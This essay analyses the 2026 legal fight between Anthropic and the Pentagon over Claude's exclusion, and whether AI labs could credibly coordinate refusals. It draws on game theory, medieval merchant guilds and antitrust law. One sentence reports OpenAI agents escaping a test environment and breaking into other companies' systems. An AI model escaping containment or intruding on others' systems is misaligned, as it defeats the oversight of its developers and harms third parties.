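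The wording partly supports each side. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. But "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions, and readers normally take a catch-all phrase to cover things like those listed before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The dictionary meaning is also broad enough to cover an accounting program that locks when a subscription lapses, because the program is under its maker's control and blocks access.

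Under the majority's reading, the main remaining check is that a secretary must first find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. This check is weak if judges defer to the secretary on both points.

The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin found that no emergency justified punishing Anthropic before hearing from it. She thought an earlier hearing would have mattered because Michael's memorandum assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which the company could have shown was impossible. She cited an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company without first letting it respond.

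In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted notice after the fact, which § 4713 allows in urgent national security cases. The majority found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), one written determination dated March 3 did not reach the company until March 19, ten days after it had sued. The government answered the company's request for reconsideration around the start of June.

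### Why both rulings stand

Neither ruling cancels the other, because Lin has no power to review a § 4713 exclusion and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but it cannot rely on the § 3252 designation, the boycott or Trump's order. Lin's ruling restrains the agencies that carried out the order but not Trump, because he was not a party to the case. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that he had exceeded his powers.

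On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also relies on the ruling's conflict with Lin's.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. That count leaves out the petitions the court turned down, but the dissent and the conflict with another court make this petition stronger than most.

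### What other labs may say and refuse

Labs remain free to speak, and even the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI. Katsas's own reasoning about timing would help a lab that the Pentagon excluded a week after the lab's chief executive published a critical essay, if the two had no contract dispute.

Refusing is riskier, because a supplier that refuses a term may face exclusion under § 4713, although a lab can decline to do business with the Pentagon at all. Refusing quietly would not prevent exclusion under that section, since the majority tied Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal, not to the publicity. Silence would also leave the lab without the free speech claim that won in San Francisco. A lab that means to refuse therefore has a legal reason to do so openly, which would also let its rivals know. Refusing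 openly is politically risky, though, because Michael held Anthropic's publicity against the company.

The majority's reading could also affect labs that signed the clause, and the Pentagon could more easily exclude a lab that is better able to enforce its safety limits. OpenAI says it keeps control of classifiers that refuse requests that cross its limits. A classifier that blocks a request in the middle of an operation fits the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" at least as well as anything Anthropic did. The Pentagon accepted those safeguards, so it is unlikely to call them a security risk soon, but it could threaten to do so when the contract comes up for renewal. Google faces less risk, because it reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks.

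The government conceded in San Francisco that no law authorized Hegseth's wider ban, but even the narrower exclusion that § 4713 allows can do some of the same damage by driving away a lab's customers outside the Pentagon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether. A company that would have to keep Claude out of half its projects and prove it had done so may find it simpler to drop Claude from all of them.

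### Whether winning is enough

Anthropic won its first order 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a lawsuit, but federal agencies had moved much faster. On February 27, the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. Lin later found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had issued unlawful orders, most of them within hours. She cleared five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that their steps were final.

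In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials hold back when they fear punishment for carrying out an illegal order. Nothing in the court's account suggests that these officials held back. The order came from the president, was not obviously illegal, and took little effort to carry out, so they had little opportunity to stall. Still, their apparent compliance means that a lab should expect the whole penalty to arrive before any judge can act.

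The § 4713 case took much longer, with the D.C. Circuit ruling more than six months after Anthropic filed it. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended at the start of September, so even a victory would have come more than three weeks after the deadline.

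The victory in San Francisco was also limited. Lin set the measures aside and barred officials from carrying them out, but her ruling does not compensate Anthropic for the business it lost in March. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose other suppliers. While her March order was in force, the Pentagon signed with eight other companies and Commerce restricted Anthropic's newest models under a different law. A lab that defeats one measure in court may have to challenge the next one separately.

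The March order still mattered despite these limits. The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed it had suffered no real stigma. Lin replied that sales made after she had blocked the measures were weak evidence of what the measures would have done. She is right, and for the same reason Anthropic's revenue is weak evidence that a company can resist alone without much harm. Anthropic had a quick, broad order that officials mostly obeyed. The Pentagon press corps also won a favorable ruling, but the department responded with new restrictions.

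Like the four law firms that sued, Anthropic won some protection that its rivals can use without having sued. But its loss in the D.C. Circuit in September affects them too. That court is the only one that can review a § 4713 exclusion, and its ruling will guide every later case unless the full court or the Supreme Court steps in. A lab that refuses the Pentagon now is less likely to win in court than Anthropic was in March, so it needs more confidence that other labs will refuse too.

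## How labs could bind themselves and each other

A lab can announce that it will refuse if its rivals do, but they have little reason to believe it if the lab loses nothing by changing its mind. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because its maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In the game where the government targets only lab A, lab B gets 7 for helping and 8 for standing by, plus any reward b the government gives it for standing by. Suppose B has arranged to lose K if it stands by. It then gets 8 + b − K for standing by, so it helps when K is more than 1 + b. With a reward of 2, K must be more than 3, which is the amount a lab loses when the government breaks its limits. Someone other than the government the labs are resisting has to be able to impose that loss.

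### Traders and cities

Medieval merchants had a similar problem with foreign rulers. A ruler who invited them could rob them once they arrived, or save money by not protecting them. A merchant's main threat was to stay away in future. In 1994 Weingast and the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom argued that merchant guilds had solved this problem, and Greif returned to the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

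That threat worked only while traders were few. Suppose 100 traders bring goods worth 10,000 marks to a city each year. The city charges a 10 percent toll and spends half of it on protecting them, so it keeps 500 marks. The market is full, so if one trader stayed away, the total would fall only to 9,999 marks. If the city leaves one trader unprotected and he never returns, it saves 5 marks now and loses 0.05 marks in each later year. With δ at 0.9, those later losses are worth 0.45 marks now, so the city gains by cheating him. If all 100 traders stayed away for good whenever the city cheated one, it would lose future income worth 4,500 marks to save 5.

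However, an embargo gives each trader a reason to break it. On the simplest curve that fits these numbers, a trader who broke it alone would have goods worth 199 marks instead of 100. The city would treat him well, because cheating him would save it about 10 marks and losing him would cost it about 90. So a trader can believe the ruler's promises just when the other merchants need him to stay away. OpenAI was in much the same position as this trader while the Pentagon was losing Claude.

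The guild enforced its embargoes by punishing members who broke them. A local guild usually controlled trade in its home town, so membership was valuable, and the guild could expel them. Flemish rules of 1240 barred a merchant who broke an embargo from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who ignored the ban. The foreign ruler could offer him privileges abroad but couldn't restore his position at home.

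The labs lack this advantage, because the government they might resist also makes and enforces the law where they live.

### What the cities show

Bruges, in Flanders, dealt with German merchants both before and after they gained the power to punish one another. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants left the city together over abuses, and two years later Bruges made a new agreement. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored those of the Germans, whose office in Bruges had no power over merchants in their home towns.

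In 1284 German towns stopped food exports to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and when Bremen refused to join, the other towns expelled its merchants from every German office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges without the help of other foreign merchants and won an agreement that Bruges kept for decades.

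By 1358 the German towns had formed a trading league, the Hansa. When it next embargoed Bruges, it threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke the embargo. Bruges tried to tempt Cologne with trade privileges, but Cologne refused. Bruges gave way in 1360 and granted privileges detailed enough "to prevent any one-sided interpretations".

The same city treated the same group of merchants better once they could discipline their own members. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from only a few episodes. Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, dispute the theory. They point out that smuggling weakened the 1358 embargo, and that the Flemish rulers afterward rewarded the main embargo-breakers, the merchants of Kampen and Nuremberg. Most trading centers had half a dozen or more rival foreign guilds. When Pisa's merchants embargoed Sicily in 1137, those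 of Genoa and Venice kept trading there. Governments also protected their merchants in other ways, as when Genoa's fleet attacked a ruler who had seized Genoese goods. Still, Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a partial embargo by a large enough guild could hurt, and that Flanders suffered in 1358–60.

On either account, guilds had power over their members but very little over rival guilds. No organization could punish OpenAI and Google for taking Anthropic's business, just as none could punish Genoa and Venice for taking Pisa's trade.

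von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, think guilds may not have needed to coerce anyone. Guilds usually embargoed a city only if it refused to compensate merchants it had failed to protect. In their model, adding a demand for compensation gives each merchant a reason of his own to stay away until the city pays, so the guild mainly has to spread information and limit its membership. For labs, this suggests that a refusal with a clear end, such as the withdrawal of a blacklisting, would be easier to sustain than an open-ended one. But the end also depends on a promise. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, offered compensation to end a Genoese embargo, and the merchants who returned lost their goods and in many cases their lives.

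### Devices open to the labs

| Device | What breaking it would cost a lab | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical published contract clauses | Embarrassment, and perhaps staff and customers | OpenAI has published part of its contract, but the labs' terms differ |
| A promise not to take a punished rival's work | The same, plus any penalty the lab sets for itself | No lab has publicly made one |
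| Shared legal funds and court briefs | Little, because a lab can stop paying or signing | Many outsiders have filed briefs, but the labs have announced no fund |
| Corporate charters and boards | Shareholder votes, delay and possibly lawsuits | Some labs have unusual boards, but no known charter fixes the two limits |
| Technical restrictions | Time and money for retraining or rebuilding | Anthropic trains some into Claude, and OpenAI says it runs classifiers |
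| Law | Penalties, until Congress changes the law | Congress has bills before it |

Identical clauses would let rivals, staff and reporters see which lab had given in. The backlash against OpenAI's first deal showed that publicity has some effect, but it did not make the company give up the contract.

A promise not to take over a punished rival's work would most directly address the bystander's reward. A lab could make the promise alone, before any dispute, and attach a penalty for breaking it. For example, it could let employees who resign over a broken promise keep shares they would otherwise forfeit. If the lab then took the contract, it would lose both the staff who resigned and their shares. But the lab could rewrite these terms unless its employees had an enforceable contract.

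Labs could set up a shared fund to pay the legal costs of any lab blacklisted over a safety limit. The fund couldn't stop a rival from signing with the Pentagon, but it could make resisting alone less expensive. If it also covered some of the lost income, it would help a small lab that couldn't survive months without federal customers.

Charters and boards can delay a change that a lab's executives want, but they will struggle to prevent it if staff and investors want it too. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within five days. Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members own no shares in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

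Technical restrictions bind a lab more firmly once it has delivered a model. If Anthropic later changed its mind, the restrictions trained into a version of Claude that the Pentagon had already installed would remain, though the next version could leave them out. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such restrictions may also make a lab easier to exclude.

Law is the strongest device because it also binds rivals, including labs that would never sign a pact. The bills before Congress would do part of this if they passed, but the labs can't pass them themselves.

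### Promises the labs have loosened

Labs have reason to doubt each other's promises, because several have weakened their own. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Google dropped its commitments on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, as its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the promise to stop alone, arguing that doing so would help little if competitors carried on.

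These changes don't show that the labs were insincere. A sincere lab in a coordination game would keep a limit only while its rivals did, but a lab looking for an excuse to drop the limit would act the same way. The promises were easy to break because each lab had written its own and could amend it. Anthropic kept its two limits despite considerable harm to itself, but it first gave up most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon. A rival could reasonably expect it to hold those two and not much else.

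OpenAI's charter makes a more ambitious promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) observes that the charter doesn't define such a project or how close it must be. Without those definitions, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise. Felstead adds that if OpenAI kept it, the resulting deal might be illegal.

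### Competitors who refuse together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that good reasons are no defense. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Two Supreme Court cases help define what kind of pact labs could legally make. The first involved about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who made their living defending poor people. The city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work out of court. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and about 90 percent of them kept to it. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies,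 then brought a case against the lawyers' association.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers because they were competitors who had jointly withheld a service from a customer to get a better price. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that the increase had given defendants better lawyers, but this did not change the ruling. Nor did it matter that the customer was a government, or that the lawyers wanted it to pass a law.

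In the other case, from 1982, the boycotters won. Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had voted in 1966 to stop buying from white merchants until officials and businesses met demands that included desegregated schools and Black police officers. The merchants sued, and a state judge awarded them more than $1.2 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The boycotters were customers who wanted equal treatment, and they did not compete with the merchants or have a commercial stake in the boycott.

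A joint refusal by the labs would resemble both boycotts in part. The labs compete for the same customer, as the lawyers did, but they would be asking for a limit on use rather than more money. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason, but a lab could not safely count on this. In the 1990 case the justices rejected the defense that the lawyers were vindicating their clients' constitutional rights. They warned that it would let government contractors escape antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations", a description that fits a labs' pact closely. They also repeated an earlier ruling that competition is presumed to improve safety along with price and quality, which undercuts the argument that safety justifies the pact. The government could also argue that the limits help the labs commercially by pleasing customers and staff.

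Petitioning the government together is much safer. In 1961 the court protected railroads that ran a publicity campaign for laws to hurt the trucking business, even though they wanted to damage a competitor. The justices explained in 1990 that the railroads had only asked for a law that would restrain trade, whereas the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get one. So the labs can jointly ask Congress to ban AI surveillance of Americans, advertise for the ban and file court briefs. But an agreement to refuse all sales to the Pentagon until Congress acts would not be safe.

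Law professors Amar and Mazzone (2025) argue in *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms* that the firms Trump threatened could lawfully have agreed not to settle. They rely on the railroad and Mississippi cases, and on a 1963 ruling that treats lawsuits as a way of petitioning the government. They reason that the firms would have been seeking government action, either a court ruling against the orders or a retreat by the White House. They admit that they are not antitrust scholars, and that firms could get into antitrust trouble by agreeing, for instance, not to use an AI tool that cut their billable hours.

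Their argument is persuasive for law firms because a firm that refuses to settle isn't withholding anything it sells. It also applies to labs that agree to fight their blacklistings in court or pay for one another's lawsuits, but it doesn't apply well to labs that agree to withhold their models, because of the 1990 ruling.

### When an assurance becomes an agreement

Labs can still reach the same limit separately, since antitrust law punishes agreements, not similar decisions made independently. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares the antitrust risk of four ways to pause dangerous AI development. A lab that pauses by itself runs little risk. Labs that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk, because a court could see the contract as a joint cut in output. The risk is somewhat lower, but still real, if each lab instead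 promises an independent auditor to pause whenever any lab's model fails a test. Labs that pause because a law requires it run no risk.

In a coordination game, labs need public assurances, which fall between a lone decision and a contract. A lab that announces "we will refuse if three others do" creates common knowledge, but a plaintiff can present its rivals' replies as acceptances of an offer.

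A lawsuit over a proposed slowdown in AI development is now testing this. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the labs to cooperate in slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that the exchange was an unlawful agreement that will make their subscriptions worth less. The companies may well win, since publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is far from signing a contract, but a lab's lawyers will now be more cautious about letting its chief executive endorse a competitor's proposal.

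### Where the labs already cooperate

Labs have cooperated most easily when none of them lost business by it. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, pays for safety research and has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Although all three had the same interest, they were unsure what the law let them share. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models for safety.

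The forum is the closest thing the labs have to a guild, but it is weak because members would lose little if expelled. An expelled lab would miss some warnings about copying, whereas a German town expelled from the Hansa lost its trade abroad. Sharing something more valuable, such as computing power, would make expulsion hurt more, but it would also look more like an illegal boycott.

Employees went further in July 2026, when more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development. They cited the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment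 and broke into other companies' systems. Because it is a petition, the signers risk little under antitrust law, but it commits no company to anything.

Company leaders have also called for rules that would bind them all. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares their proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Hassabis prefers a body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. All three want outside testing of the most capable models.

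In each of these plans the government punishes defectors, as a guild would. That suits a slowdown, which the government might also want, but not a limit on the government's own use of a model, unless Congress or the courts impose that limit on the Pentagon.

### Antitrust as a weapon

A government that wanted to break up a pact between labs could start with a civil or criminal case from the Justice Department or a civil one from the FTC. State attorneys general and customers could also sue. An investigation alone would let officials demand the labs' messages to one another. If prosecutors treated the pact as a criminal cartel, each company could be fined up to $100 million and its executives imprisoned for up to ten years. The Justice Department also promises immunity to the first company that confesses to such a cartel. This is meant to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does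 better by confessing before the others do.

An antitrust threat can deter a pact even when a penalty is unlikely. In the two-lab game, successful joint resistance is worth 7 and folding is worth 5. If a pact carries a 10 percent chance of an antitrust penalty of 20, the expected value of resisting together falls by 2, to 5, which is no better than folding.

Officials can also choose whom to reassure. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts. The law firm Pillsbury quotes Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that cooperation that helps competition is "not only permissible but also encouraged". The Competitive Enterprise Institute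 (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for specific guidance on AI safety and security.

Felstead suggests that Congress could also extend two existing laws. One treats joint research ventures more leniently under antitrust law but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow such agreements when a lab discovers a specific danger. The other law exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

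These proposals would help with testing, warnings and perhaps pauses, but none is meant to cover a joint refusal to sell to the military. They could even make such a refusal harder, because a lab that needs the Justice Department's approval for its safety work has one more reason not to anger the administration. AI companies have already asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a hostile answer, in which the administration accuses the labs of using safety to keep out competitors.

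### A cartel against an elected government

There is historical support for that suspicion. Greif, who thinks the guilds made trade safer, writes that the Hansa later used its strength to crush other groups of traders, whether or not those groups were more efficient. A handful of companies that could jointly deny a technology to the military could also act together to raise prices, block new rivals or defeat a safety law they disliked, even if they had first joined forces for a good cause.

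The best reply is that the danger depends on what the labs agree to. They could publish the agreement, open it to any lab, leave out prices, and confine it to a few uses that Congress has not specifically authorized. The agreement would lapse if Congress voted to allow those uses. Elected representatives would then have the last word, which they have not had on the "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon could also build its own model, though that would take years.

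This answers much of the objection, but Congress can take years to vote, and the military might need the forbidden use in the meantime. The labs might also add a fourth or fifth limit once they had learned to act together. A shared legal fund raises neither problem. It would leave the Pentagon free to buy from any willing lab, and it would protect a company that refused a future administration's demands for more safety as well as one that refused Hegseth's demands.
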